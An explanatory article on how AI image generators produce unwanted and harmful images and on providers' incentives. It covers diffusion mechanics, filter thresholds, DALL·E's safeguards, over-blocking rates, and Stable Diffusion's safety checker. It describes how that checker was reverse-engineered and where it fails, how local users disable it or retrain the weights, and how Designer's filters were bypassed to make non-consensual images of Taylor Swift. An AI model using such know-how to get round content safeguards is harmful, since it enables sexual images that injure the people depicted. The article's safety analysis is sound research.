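# Unwanted and harmful images from AI image generators: the incentives of providers and users

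## What providers, users and the people depicted each want

An AI image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description (the prompt) or alters a picture the user uploads. Well-known examples are Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, the FLUX models from the German company Black Forest Labs, and OpenAI's DALL·E series, since replaced by an image tool inside ChatGPT. The general public first gained access to such programs in 2022. By September 2026, OpenAI alone counted more than 3 billion generated images a week, according to The Next Web.

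An unwanted image here means an output that the user did not ask for and does not want. A harmful image is one that injures someone, whether or not the user wanted it. The injured party is often a depicted person, meaning a real person who appears in the image and is usually not the user. The provider is the company that trains, releases or runs the generator. Its users are customers who can complain, cancel or switch to a competitor. The provider usually has no dealings with the depicted person, who may never learn that the image exists.

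### From a prompt to a picture

Many generators are diffusion models. To train one, a provider takes a large collection of captioned pictures, spoils each with random noise, and has a neural network estimate the noise. Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, write the spoiled picture as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the original picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number $t$ grows, so hardly any of the picture remains at the late steps. Training adjusts the network to minimize the squared difference between its estimate and the real noise. A network that estimates the noise well at every step can also start from pure noise and clean it up into a new picture.

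Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, worked out the design behind Stable Diffusion. A prompt goes through it like this:

1. The software fills a small grid with random numbers. The grid is a compressed ("latent") stand-in for the picture, which saves computing power, because most of the data in a full-size picture records detail that people barely notice.
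2. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers.
3. The network estimates the noise in the grid. Layers that perform an operation known as cross-attention connect each part of the grid to the words of the prompt.
4. The software removes some of that noise and goes back to step 3. The diffusion models of 2021 needed anywhere from 25 to 1,000 rounds.
5. A decoder expands the clean grid into a full-size picture in a single pass.

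Step 3 usually happens twice per round, once with the prompt and once without it. The software then blends the two estimates. If $a$ is the estimate without the prompt and $b$ the estimate with it, the blend that Maleki and Pourmoazemi describe comes to

$$a + \lambda\,(b - a)$$

When $\lambda$ is 0, the prompt has no effect. At 1, the result is the ordinary prompted estimate, and above 1 the software exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes. The network uses patterns in its training pictures to fill in everything the prompt leaves open. A prompt for a person at a picnic, for example, leaves open the person's age, sex and clothes. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the provider's own document on the model's risks and tests, reports that public image collections can contain a surplus of sexualised pictures of women. As a result, the network probably sexualises women in some images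 even when the prompt has nothing to do with sex.

Editing lets the user supply a picture as well as an instruction. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, trained one network to model $p(x \mid y, c)$, the probability of an output picture $x$ given an uploaded picture $y$ and an instruction $c$. If the user uploads nothing, the network can generate a picture from the instruction alone. If the user uploads a photograph, the software encodes it and places the encoding alongside the picture in progress, so that the network can carry a face or a dress from the photograph into the new picture. An edit takes three to five seconds. Batifol and colleagues treat a faithful likeness as a mark of quality and measured it by comparing facial features before and after each edit.

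Photo editing is a large change for the people depicted. A generator that works from text alone can draw a recognisable celebrity because its training data held many pictures of that celebrity, but it cannot draw the user's neighbour. An editor can do so with one photograph of the neighbour. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT an image editor, its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) acknowledged that, without safeguards, the tool could alter photographs in ways "detrimental to the people depicted".

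*CREval* (2026) describes a shift in editing models from plain diffusion towards transformers and a related training method, flow matching. The GPT-4o generator is autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece. These technical changes do not affect who gains and who loses from a given picture.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider sees every request, can refuse it, and can inspect the picture before the user does. An open-weight model has parameters (the weights) that anyone can download, run and alter. Rombach and colleagues put theirs online. Once a user has downloaded the model, the provider no longer sees the requests or the pictures.

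OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test that shows how much a provider's checks matter. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts written to provoke violations of its rules. In its standard mode, the model produced 685 images that broke the rules, or 22%. The checks around the model caught all but 27 of these, whereas someone running the same weights at home without the checks would have had all 685.

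A company that releases weights therefore has to build in its precautions beforehand. For one version of FLUX.1 Kontext, Batifol and colleagues used filtering and adversarial training against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images, which are nude or sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. But anyone who has the weights can train them further. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) covers five open models, including community-made variants that bypass the original content restrictions.

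### Four cases

Two questions separate the cases: did the user want the picture, and does it injure anyone else?

| | Injures nobody else | Injures someone else |
|---|---|---|
| User wanted it | A parent edits a family photograph | Strangers have a chatbot undress a woman in her own photograph |
| User did not want it | A woman asks for a portrait of herself in sportswear and gets a topless one | A broadcaster widens a photograph of a politician and the software bares her midriff |

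A writer for the photography magazine Digital Camera World gave a service named Photo AI 30 pictures of herself, clothed and mostly of her face, and asked for a shot in a blue yoga outfit in front of the Taj Mahal. One result was "a completely topless shot", she writes in *We need to address AI's obsession with boobs*. The avatar app Lensa, which ran on Stable Diffusion, produced topless images more often. *Avatars Gone Wild* describes how a reporter for MIT Technology Review generated 100 avatars of herself, of which 16 were topless and another 14 wore revealing outfits, although Lensa's terms barred nudes. A pack of 100 cost about six dollars on top of a subscription.

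When the user is both the person depicted and the paying customer, unrequested nudity is a product defect that the provider has a commercial reason to fix. Before launching DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that innocent prompts, including one for an individual enjoying "a leisurely picnic in the park", sometimes produced suggestive images. It built a classifier to detect them. When the classifier flagged an image, the system ran the prompt again and steered the denoising away from whatever had triggered it. OpenAI reported that the rate of suggestive images fell to 0.7% on prompts it had chosen to provoke them.

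In January 2024 the Nine Network broadcast an altered photograph of Georgie Purcell, a member of parliament in the Australian state of Victoria, with enlarged breasts and a bare midriff. In the original she wears a dress. *Adobe casts doubt on Nine's photo-editing excuse* (The New Daily, 2024) reports that Nine apologised and blamed the AI in Adobe's software, which Adobe disputed. TJ Thomson of RMIT University explained how Nine's account could have been true. Photoshop can extend a photograph beyond its edges. If the photograph shows Purcell from head to hips, the software continues the dress, but if someone has cropped it at the neck or mid-torso, the software has to generate what lies below and could plausibly produce a bare midriff. If this happened, Nine did not want the picture and had to apologise for it, so Adobe's customer had a grievance as well as the person depicted. Still, someone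 at Nine had to let the picture through, and no change to the software would have removed that step.

A provider can satisfy its user and still harm the person depicted. Vicens and Satter report in *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos of women* that strangers asked the chatbot Grok to undress a musician in a photograph down to a bikini. A user who gets such a picture has no complaint and may well come back for more, while all the harm falls on someone who is not a customer.

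Providers' and users' interests also diverge when a provider blocks a picture that would have harmed nobody. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o image generation, it allowed no edits to photographs of children, which blocked the parent in the table as well as the abuser. It enforced the rule with a classifier that sorts uploads into child, adult and no realistic person, tuned to label doubtful cases as children. OpenAI reported that in a test on nearly 4,000 images the classifier caught 97% of the children, but one in five of its "child" labels was wrong. Some adults were presumably unable to edit their own portraits.

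Over-blocking is the refusal of requests that the provider's own rules allow. It is common enough to have its own benchmark, *OVERT* (2025), a collection of harmless prompts that image models are likely to refuse. OpenAI measured both over-blocking and unsafe results on several thousand conversations that outside testers had written to get round its rules. With filters on prompts and pictures only, 4.5% of the results were unsafe and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. When OpenAI let the chat model refuse requests as well, unsafe results fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%.

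Providers' written rules mostly reflect harms that also affect the provider. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the usage policies of seven image platforms and technology companies and grouped the risks into content that offends users, content that exposes companies to copyright claims, and political content that stirs public controversy. A sexual picture of a private person fits this scheme only as pornography, which is included because it offends users. That reason doesn't apply when the user asked for the picture. Zhang and colleagues also say that developers tend to deal with pornography first and neglect other risks, but their results give this only limited support. One open model, PixArt, produced explicit pictures for 21% of the prompts that sought them and gory pictures for 91% of the prompts that sought those, but the other seven models produced explicit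 pictures for between 71% and 98%.

### Where a provider can step in

A provider can intervene at seven points, which come in this order:

1. It can filter the training data, so that the model never sees explicit pictures. OpenAI loosened its broadest filters for DALL·E 3, because they had removed disproportionately many pictures of women.
2. It can alter the model weights by retraining the model until it no longer produces a chosen kind of content, a technique known as concept erasure. Zhang and colleagues tried nine ways of making a model safer from the inside and found that they struggle with several kinds of content at once.
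3. A prompt filter blocks a request before any picture exists. It can miss innocent words that stand in for forbidden ones.
4. Prompt rewriting changes the request automatically on its way to the image model. ChatGPT, for instance, took the names of public figures out of prompts for DALL·E 3.
5. An output classifier inspects the finished picture and decides whether the user sees it. In the ChatGPT Images 2.0 test it caught 87.3% of the violating pictures, against 77.2% for the check on prompts and 96.1% for both together, as OpenAI reported.
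6. Account enforcement removes the user. OpenAI bans accounts that upload known CSAM and reports them to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such material.
7. Labels tell later viewers that a picture came from a generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes both provenance metadata, a signed record attached to the file, and an invisible watermark in the pixels.

A company that releases its weights keeps full control of only the first two. It can ship a filter or a watermark with the model, but anyone who downloads the package can switch them off.

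### How sure a provider has to be

Filters estimate how likely content is to be harmful. The moderation model in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) returns a score for each category of harm as well as a yes or no, and a company that uses the scores can choose its own cut-off. The following example uses invented figures to show where a provider that cared only about its own finances would set that cut-off.

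Suppose that each picture the provider serves earns it $V$, that a harmful picture costs it $L$, and that a given request has probability $p$ of leading to harm. Serving the request is worth $V - pL$ on average and blocking it is worth nothing, so the provider blocks when

$$p > \frac{V}{L}$$

With $V$ at 4 cents and $L$ at 4 dollars, the threshold is 1%. If the depicted person loses 400 dollars and we use that loss instead of the provider's, the threshold drops to 0.01%, which is a hundred times stricter.

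Requests that fall between the two thresholds are profitable for the provider but cause larger losses to the people depicted. If a million requests each carry a 0.5% chance of harm, the provider earns 40,000 dollars from serving them and loses 20,000 on the 5,000 harmful pictures, leaving a profit of 20,000. The people in those pictures lose 2 million dollars in total. A fuller count would include what users gain beyond the price they pay, which would raise the threshold that takes everyone into account. If each picture were worth an extra 40 cents to its user, that threshold would rise from 0.01% to about 0.11%, which is still about nine times stricter than the provider's own.

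Law, reputation and business partners can all raise $L$. A court can order damages, a scandal can drive away subscribers and advertisers, and a payment company or an app store can threaten to withdraw its service. If a court made the provider pay the 400 dollars in one harmful case out of ten, $L$ would rise from 4 dollars to 44 and the threshold would fall to about 0.09%. Partial liability thus brings the provider's threshold much closer to 0.01%, but the threshold reaches that level only if the provider pays in practically every case.

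Competition raises $V$. If one block in a hundred loses the provider a subscription worth 20 dollars, then serving a picture instead of blocking it saves 20 cents on average, on top of the 4 cents it earns, and the threshold rises to 6%. Users do not want nudity they did not request, so serving it earns the provider nothing and may lose the customer. The provider therefore has reason to block it at almost any probability, even if no court forces it to.

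### Why most blocks fall on permitted requests

Because violating requests are rare, even a good filter can block more acceptable requests than violating ones. In another example with invented figures, a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 0.1% violate its rules. Its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, so each day it blocks 9,500 violating requests and 99,900 acceptable ones.

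| | Requests a day | Blocked | Served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Permitted | 9,990,000 | 99,900 | 9,890,100 |

The filter blocks 109,400 requests, and the rules allow about 91% of them. A user who knows only that their request was blocked has good reason to think the block was a mistake.

The invented rates are fairly close to measured ones. The 95% catch rate is close to the 96.1% that OpenAI's two layers reached together, although they caught only 87.5% in the model's slower "thinking" mode. OpenAI's GPT-4o filters wrongly refused 0.4% of permitted requests, compared with the invented 1%, when tested on prompts meant to resemble real use. That rose to 0.7% when the chat model could refuse too. The invented volume is the least accurate figure. Three billion images a week is about 430 million a day, and at that scale the invented rates would give about 21,000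 missed violations and 4.3 million wrongful blocks every day.

The provider is also much more likely to hear about wrongful blocks than about missed violations. Each of the 99,900 users with a wrongly blocked request knows about it at once and can complain or leave. The 500 users whose violating requests went through got what they asked for, and any person depicted in those pictures will find out late or never. If the provider loosened the filter so that it wrongly blocked only 0.1% of permitted requests but caught only 80% of violating ones, wrongful blocks would drop from 99,900 a day to 9,990, and missed violations would rise from 500 to 2,000. A provider that judged the filter by customer complaints would see this as a great improvement.

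## 2022: DALL·E 2 as a guarded service, Stable Diffusion as a public download

OpenAI has long since replaced DALL·E 2, and newer open-weight models have overtaken the first versions of Stable Diffusion. In 2022, both models' providers had to deal with sexual material among their many training pictures from the internet, but they released the models in nearly opposite ways. OpenAI kept DALL·E 2 on its own servers and admitted users slowly, while the startup Stability AI put Stable Diffusion online for anyone to download.

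### Cleaning DALL·E 2's training data

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. In a 2022 account of how it prepared them, OpenAI said it removed sexual and violent pictures because a model trained on them would produce explicit images on request and might also produce them for innocent prompts. The same filter could therefore protect users from unwanted images and other people from harmful ones.

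OpenAI built a classifier for each kind of content. Its staff wrote a definition, gathered a few hundred examples and counter-examples, then had people label the pictures most likely to correct the classifier's mistakes. To reduce false alarms, people labelled pictures that the current version had flagged. To find pictures the classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions on different portions of the labelled data, identified the explicit pictures they often failed to flag, and had people label similar pictures from the unlabelled collection.

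For the final filtering pass, OpenAI chose a cut-off that would remove nearly all explicit images, even if it also removed many harmless ones. The filters removed about 5% of the collection, and most of the removed images broke no rule. OpenAI reasoned that training the model on more data later would be much easier than removing what it had already learned.

Filtering the training data seems to have removed more images of women than of men. In the captions, the word "woman" became 14% less frequent after filtering, and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI also trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy generated more men than women, and the filtered copy generated almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers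 used for filtering might also be biased.

OpenAI corrected this by making some of the surviving pictures count for more. It trained another classifier on equal samples from both collections to guess which one a picture $x$ came from, and gave each picture the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of being "unfiltered", its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and training counts the model's error on that picture four times. OpenAI gave the example of a collection, half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, leaving one-third dogs. The formula gives each remaining dog a weight of 1.5 and each cat 0.75, which restores the even split.

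OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier crude, because a precise one might simply have learned the filter's rule. With the weights applied, the words "man" and "woman" both came within 1% of their original frequency. OpenAI acknowledged that word counts are only a rough measure of what a model draws. Still, the method let the model learn from pictures of women about as often as before without putting the explicit ones back.

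OpenAI also removed near-duplicates from the training data, because the predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced a training picture instead of making a new one. A copy is no use to someone who wants an original image, and it may expose the provider to a copyright claim or reduce the privacy of a person whose photograph was in the collection. In a test with 50,000 prompts from the training data, OpenAI found a few hundred copies. Almost all were simple graphics that occurred many times in slightly different forms, such as one clock face showing different hours.

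Comparing every picture with every other would have taken too much computing, so OpenAI grouped similar pictures and compared them only within their groups. It did this with five different groupings, which together found 97% of the duplicate pairs in a sample. The clean-up removed almost a quarter of the collection. Human judges slightly preferred the pictures from a model trained on what remained, and OpenAI found no copies when it repeated its test. The makers of the first Stable Diffusion did not remove duplicates, and CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* reports that the model memorised some duplicated pictures.

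### From 200 testers to an open service

OpenAI first gave access to DALL·E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, according to *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (OpenAI, 2022). In May 2022 it started admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. By then users had made more than 3 million images, according to *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022). OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts involved.

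That comes to at most 450 violations, and fewer if users kept only some of their images. The number is low, but OpenAI had chosen many of these users itself, and the count leaves out any violations its checks missed.

Realistic faces were the most tightly restricted subject. OpenAI at first asked users not to share photorealistic images containing faces. Jang linked the request to work on biases the model had inherited from its training data, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) attributed it to fear of fraud with fake pictures of celebrities and politicians. In June OpenAI allowed users to share the faces of invented people, saying its system could now block attempts to depict public figures. In July it was still rejecting uploaded photographs with realistic faces, to prevent deceptive images, but by September it had begun to let users upload and edit faces,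 relying on new safety software.

The order makes sense from the point of view of the people depicted. An invented face belongs to nobody, so OpenAI gave up little protection by allowing invented faces first. Blocking images of public figures does not protect a private person in an uploaded photograph.

On 20 July OpenAI began inviting a million people from its waiting list and selling credits at 15 dollars for 115, or about 13 cents each (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). When it ended the waiting list in September, it said that its filters had become better at rejecting sexual and violent requests and that it had built new ways to detect misuse (OpenAI, 2022). It had also argued in July that wider access would teach it about real use and so improve its safety systems. That may well be true, but by then every new user was also a possible buyer of credits.

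By November more than 3 million people were making over 4 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). If users had downloaded or shared all of these images, then at May's rates OpenAI's reviewers would have received up to 2,000 flagged images a day and confirmed 600 of them as violations.

OpenAI acknowledged in its risk document for DALL·E 2 that even a harmless preview could encourage others to invest in similar technology, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database that quotes the document. A comparable model that anyone could download appeared four months after the preview began, whether or not DALL·E 2 encouraged it.

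### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

Stability AI first gave Stable Diffusion to just over a thousand researchers, as ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) describes. ActuIA reported that the model leaked and that users of the forum 4chan were soon making nude images with it. On 22 August, twelve days after announcing the researchers' version, Stability AI released the model to everyone.

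Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards. One was a licence that made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. The other was a safety checker, switched on by default, that removed pictures that "may not be desired by the model user". Users could readily adjust it. By this description, the checker protected users from unwanted images but did little to stop someone trying to make a nude picture of another person.

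Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the public code how the checker operates. It relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both pictures and phrases into long lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP's training makes the embedding of a picture point in roughly the same direction as the embedding of a phrase that describes it. The checker takes the embedding $e$ of the finished picture and measures its similarity to 17 stored embeddings $c_1, \dots, c_{17}$, each standing for a forbidden concept. It blacks out the picture if, for any of them,

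$$\frac{e \cdot c_i}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert} > t_i$$

where $t_i$ is the threshold for that concept. Three more embeddings stand for "special care" concepts. If the picture comes close to one of these, the checker lowers the 17 thresholds, so that a weaker resemblance is enough to block it.

The filter's code was public, but the concepts it checked for appeared only as numbers. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert, a contributor to the model's documentation, wrote that this was meant to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The team behind the filter gave Rando and colleagues a different reason: it wanted to spare users the explicit terms. The researchers recovered the concepts by computing embeddings for lists of likely words, and matched 15 of the 17 exactly.

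All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex, and the three special ones concerned children. The checker had no concept for violence or gore. Even a violent picture of a child could pass, because the special concepts only tightened the rules on sexual content. Stable Diffusion also placed no limits on realistic pictures of real people, which DALL·E prohibited at the time. The checker compared pictures with general concepts, so it could not distinguish a nude picture of a real person from one of an invented figure.

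The checker made mistakes in both directions on nudity too. Rando and colleagues found explicit pictures that it let through, and it blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. When they put Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman in the same prompt, it blocked none. Schramowski (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, found that the checker raised too many false alarms for use in research, but considered it suitable for warning users. Users could need such warnings because Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate pictures even from some prompts that seemed harmless.

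The checker is an output classifier, separate from the model. On a home computer, the finished picture is already on the user's machine when the check begins, and the user decides which software runs there. Boykis (2022) noted that the model available for local use had no safety filter, only warnings against misuse in its documentation. An optional check works well for people who do not want to see nudity, since they have no reason to turn it off. It gives almost no protection to a depicted person, because the user making the picture must choose to leave it on.

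### The dispute over open release

Stability AI's main argument for releasing Stable Diffusion publicly was access. It wrote in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* that few people can afford to train such a model but many can do something incredible with one, and that version 1 had already led to hundreds of other models and projects. Another argument was that openness helps research. Stable Diffusion's training pictures came from the public collection LAION-5B, and in presenting that collection, Schuhmann (2022) complained that closed datasets had concentrated work in a few industrial laboratories. Stability AI later wrote in *Stable Safety* that open models let researchers and authorities "look under the hood".

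The study of the safety checker is good evidence for that last claim. Rando and colleagues could test the checker because its code was public, whereas OpenAI had never published the exact concepts that DALL·E blocked. But they found the checker's gaps after the release, when Stability AI could no longer fix the copies people had downloaded.

Stability AI compared its models to paintbrushes, typewriters and Photoshop when discussing who is responsible for the pictures they produce. It told the US Congress in *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023) that the "user ultimately determines the content and usage" of a picture. That is a fair description when someone asks for a nude picture of a neighbour, but it fits badly when a user asks for an ordinary portrait and gets a nude one, because the provider selected the training pictures.

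Before the public release, critics objected that Stable Diffusion lacked DALL·E's barriers against fake pictures of public figures. Rando and colleagues wanted slower, staged releases and thought that removing sensitive training pictures would prevent far more misuse than any check on the output. The model's makers had warned in their documentation that LAION-5B contained adult material and that the model was unfit for products without further safeguards. Researchers later found images of child abuse in LAION-5B as well. Reddit soon closed several forums for AI-generated pornography under its rule against non-consensual intimate images.

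Much of the dispute was about whether a licence could replace a filter. Stable Diffusion's licence prohibited exploitative use, but no one can enforce a licence without first finding the offender, and Stability AI could not see what people made on their own computers.

### Version 2.0 and the retreat in 2.1

In late November 2022 Stability AI followed the critics' advice on training data. For Stable Diffusion 2.0 it filtered the pictures with a detector from LAION, the group behind the dataset. The detector scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe, and Stability AI discarded everything above 0.1.

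Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, explained the decision in a message quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." (NSFW, "not safe for work", usually means sexual material.) A model that has learned both can combine them, and Stability AI could not block prompts to the downloaded model because it never saw them. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* said that Midjourney, by contrast, felt free to train on sexual pictures because it could filter prompts.

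Many users were furious. Some complained on Reddit that Stability AI had "nerfed" the model, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022), and others spoke of censorship. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Some of the anger was about nudity, but the model also produced worse human figures, and users could no longer add Greg Rutkowski's name to a prompt to imitate the fantasy painter, who had called the flood of imitations "terrifying".

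Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company admitted that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and said it had listened to its users and made the filter less aggressive. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* gives the new threshold as 0.98.

With its filter threshold at 0.1, Stability AI discarded even some pictures that the detector rated probably harmless, but after raising the threshold to 0.98, it kept some rated very probably unsafe. The company maintained that the looser filter still removed adult content, which would be true only if nearly all such pictures scored above 0.98.

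Some of what users had lost in version 2.0 was due to its new text encoder rather than the nudity filter. Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data OpenAI had not published, while version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on public data. Mostaque said that Stability AI had not removed artists' works, and that OpenAI's data had contained "loads of celebrities and artists" while LAION's did not. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, thought it reasonable to assume that Stability AI also hoped to avoid lawsuits.

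Version 2.1 makes it possible to separate the two causes, at least roughly, since it kept OpenCLIP and changed the filter.

| What users noticed in 2.0 | Likely cause | What happened in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Little nudity | Training filter at 0.1 | Threshold raised to 0.98 |
| Fewer and poorer human figures | The filter's false alarms | Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands |
| Artists' names no longer worked | New text encoder | Same encoder; Stability AI reported better art styles in general |
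| Weaker likenesses of celebrities | New encoder, perhaps also the loss of pictures of people | Same encoder; Stability AI reported better images of people and pop culture |

Some of the improvement may have come from extra training, because the smaller version of 2.1 had 220,000 training steps on top of the 1.4 million that went into 2.0.

The nudity filters used by OpenAI and Stability AI had both removed too many harmless pictures of people. OpenAI gave more weight to the pictures that remained. Stability AI let rejected pictures back in, very likely including some explicit ones. Stability AI may have had little choice, because reweighting restores a balance between groups but cannot replace the variety lost to a very strict filter.

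### Costs to the provider, choices for the user

OpenAI paid for the computing behind every picture, for the filters, and for the people who reviewed what the filters flagged. But it earned money on each credit, could close an abuser's account, and could change a rule for all users at once, as it did with its rule on faces. It also knew what its users were doing, so it could hardly claim ignorance in a scandal.

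Stability AI avoided most of these running costs for the downloaded model, because users supplied their own computers and nobody at the company had to review their pictures. (It did bear such costs for DreamStudio, its hosted service.) But its most effective safeguard was now the choice of training data. A mistake in a prompt filter can be corrected in an afternoon, whereas changing the training data meant training the model again, and version 1 had taken about 150,000 hours of processor time.

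A DALL·E user who disliked a filter could reword the request, complain or go elsewhere. Stable Diffusion users could run the model without the checker, stay with version 1, which they already had, or train the content missing from version 2.0 back in. Mostaque recommended such training, comparing the model to a pizza base that others could top, and Creative Bloq noted that third parties could restore what Stability AI had removed in their own releases. One training technique, DreamBooth, can add a subject such as a private person to the model. It needs only five to ten pictures of the subject, according to Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*.

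These alternatives weakened Stability AI's reasons for being strict. The filter in version 2.0 annoyed people who wanted ordinary portraits, while anyone determined to make nude pictures of others could keep using the older model. Keeping the filter as it was would have lost Stability AI users for a modest gain in safety, and the company relaxed it in about two weeks. The people who might be depicted had no comparable influence. Someone who found a fake of herself made with DALL·E 2 could report it to a company able to trace and close the account, but no company could do that for a picture made with a downloaded model.

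## 2023 and 2024: hosted generators rewrite and refuse requests

In October 2023 OpenAI put DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT. Willison (2023) noted in *Now add a walrus* that the user describes a picture to ChatGPT, which writes the prompt for the image model. This tends to improve the picture, because ChatGPT fills in details that a short request leaves out. It also lets OpenAI change a request instead of refusing it, and the user may never notice.

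### Five checks around DALL·E 3

OpenAI listed five safeguards in the model's system card, besides the filtering of its training data:

1. ChatGPT can refuse to write a prompt.
2. Classifiers scan the conversation and refuse messages that seem to break the rules.
3. Blocklists stop requests containing certain words or names. OpenAI compiled them from its experience with DALL·E 2, its own search for risks and the results of early users.
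4. ChatGPT rewrites the request. It removes the names of public figures, describes branded objects in generic terms and adds details about the people in the scene.
5. An output classifier checks the finished picture.

In a request for an image of Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a Hawaiian beach, rewriting replaced his name with "a political leader". Even with the name removed, an early version of OpenAI's generator sometimes drew a famous person. In a trial with more than 100,000 requests, OpenAI found about 3,500 images of public figures, including some from requests that named none. It then extended the blocklist and added a classifier to detect famous faces in the generated images.

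OpenAI ran two tests of whether the system still produced images of public figures. The first used 500 prompts, written by GPT-4, that asked for public figures. The early version put a public figure in 2.5% of the images, and the launch version in none. The second test used 500 prompts from the trial that had seemed likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% still did. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image component refused another 29.0%, and the remaining 36.5% or so produced pictures without a public figure. Almost two-thirds of these requests therefore produced no picture. They came from real use and asked for public figures less openly than GPT-4's prompts, so some of the refused users had probably wanted something else.

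To train its output classifier for sexual images, OpenAI first labelled pictures by their prompts, treating every picture from an unsafe prompt as unsafe. Many of those pictures were harmless, so the labels were often wrong. OpenAI corrected them with a Microsoft service that scores images, using a cut-off chosen after people had checked 1,024 pictures.

The classifier also missed pictures in which only a small area was explicit. OpenAI trained it on harmless pictures with part of an explicit picture pasted over a fifth of each. It added a matching set with harmless patches, because the classifier could otherwise have learned to react to any pasted patch. OpenAI also had the classifier check three sections of each picture instead of only the centre.

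| | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit pictures caught, "alpha" test set | 73.5% | 93.9% |
| Explicit pictures caught, 64 hard cases | 1.6% | 78.1% |
| False alarms, general test set | 22.3% | 10.4% |

Better training data reduced both missed violations and false alarms, but it cost OpenAI engineering time, which a change of cut-off does not.

OpenAI also used this classifier to reduce sexual imagery that users had not requested. The 0.7% rate it reported on its provocative test prompts is hard to interpret because it gave no starting rate. The rate in ordinary use may well be lower, but OpenAI generally relied on classifiers to judge its test results, so the count may leave out images the classifiers missed. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting the thresholds so that the safeguard did not reduce quality.

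### Taylor Swift and Microsoft Designer

In January 2024 sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift drew more than 45 million views on X before they came down, according to the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Designer* page. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the forum 4chan and a Telegram channel where people made such images with Designer, a Microsoft image tool that used DALL·E 3. DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes* reports that Microsoft could not confirm that Designer had made the images on X.

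Microsoft's rules already prohibited sexual images of real people, and it had warned that users could lose access after repeated attempts. It then strengthened Designer's filtering of prompts, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). The change apparently worked, since B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* quotes a user complaining that prompts for several celebrities were "all just showing generic girls now".

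The pressure on Microsoft came from outside the Telegram channel, whose members had no reason to complain. The White House press secretary said the administration was alarmed, the Columbia Journalism Review reported, and X temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name. SiliconANGLE remarked sourly that deepfakes had become worth a White House briefing only once they targeted "America's sweetheart". A private woman could not have caused Microsoft nearly as much trouble. However, a generator that took only text prompts could not have drawn a private woman's likeness anyway, so a filter on famous names suited Microsoft's tool.

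Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, had warned the company before the Swift images spread. He reported a way around DALL·E 3's safeguards on 1 December 2023, and Microsoft directed him to OpenAI. After hearing nothing back, he published a letter asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. He then deleted the letter because, he says, Microsoft's lawyers demanded it. In replies printed by GeekWire, both companies said they had investigated and that his technique did not bypass their filters. It is therefore unclear whether acting on his report would have stopped the Swift images.

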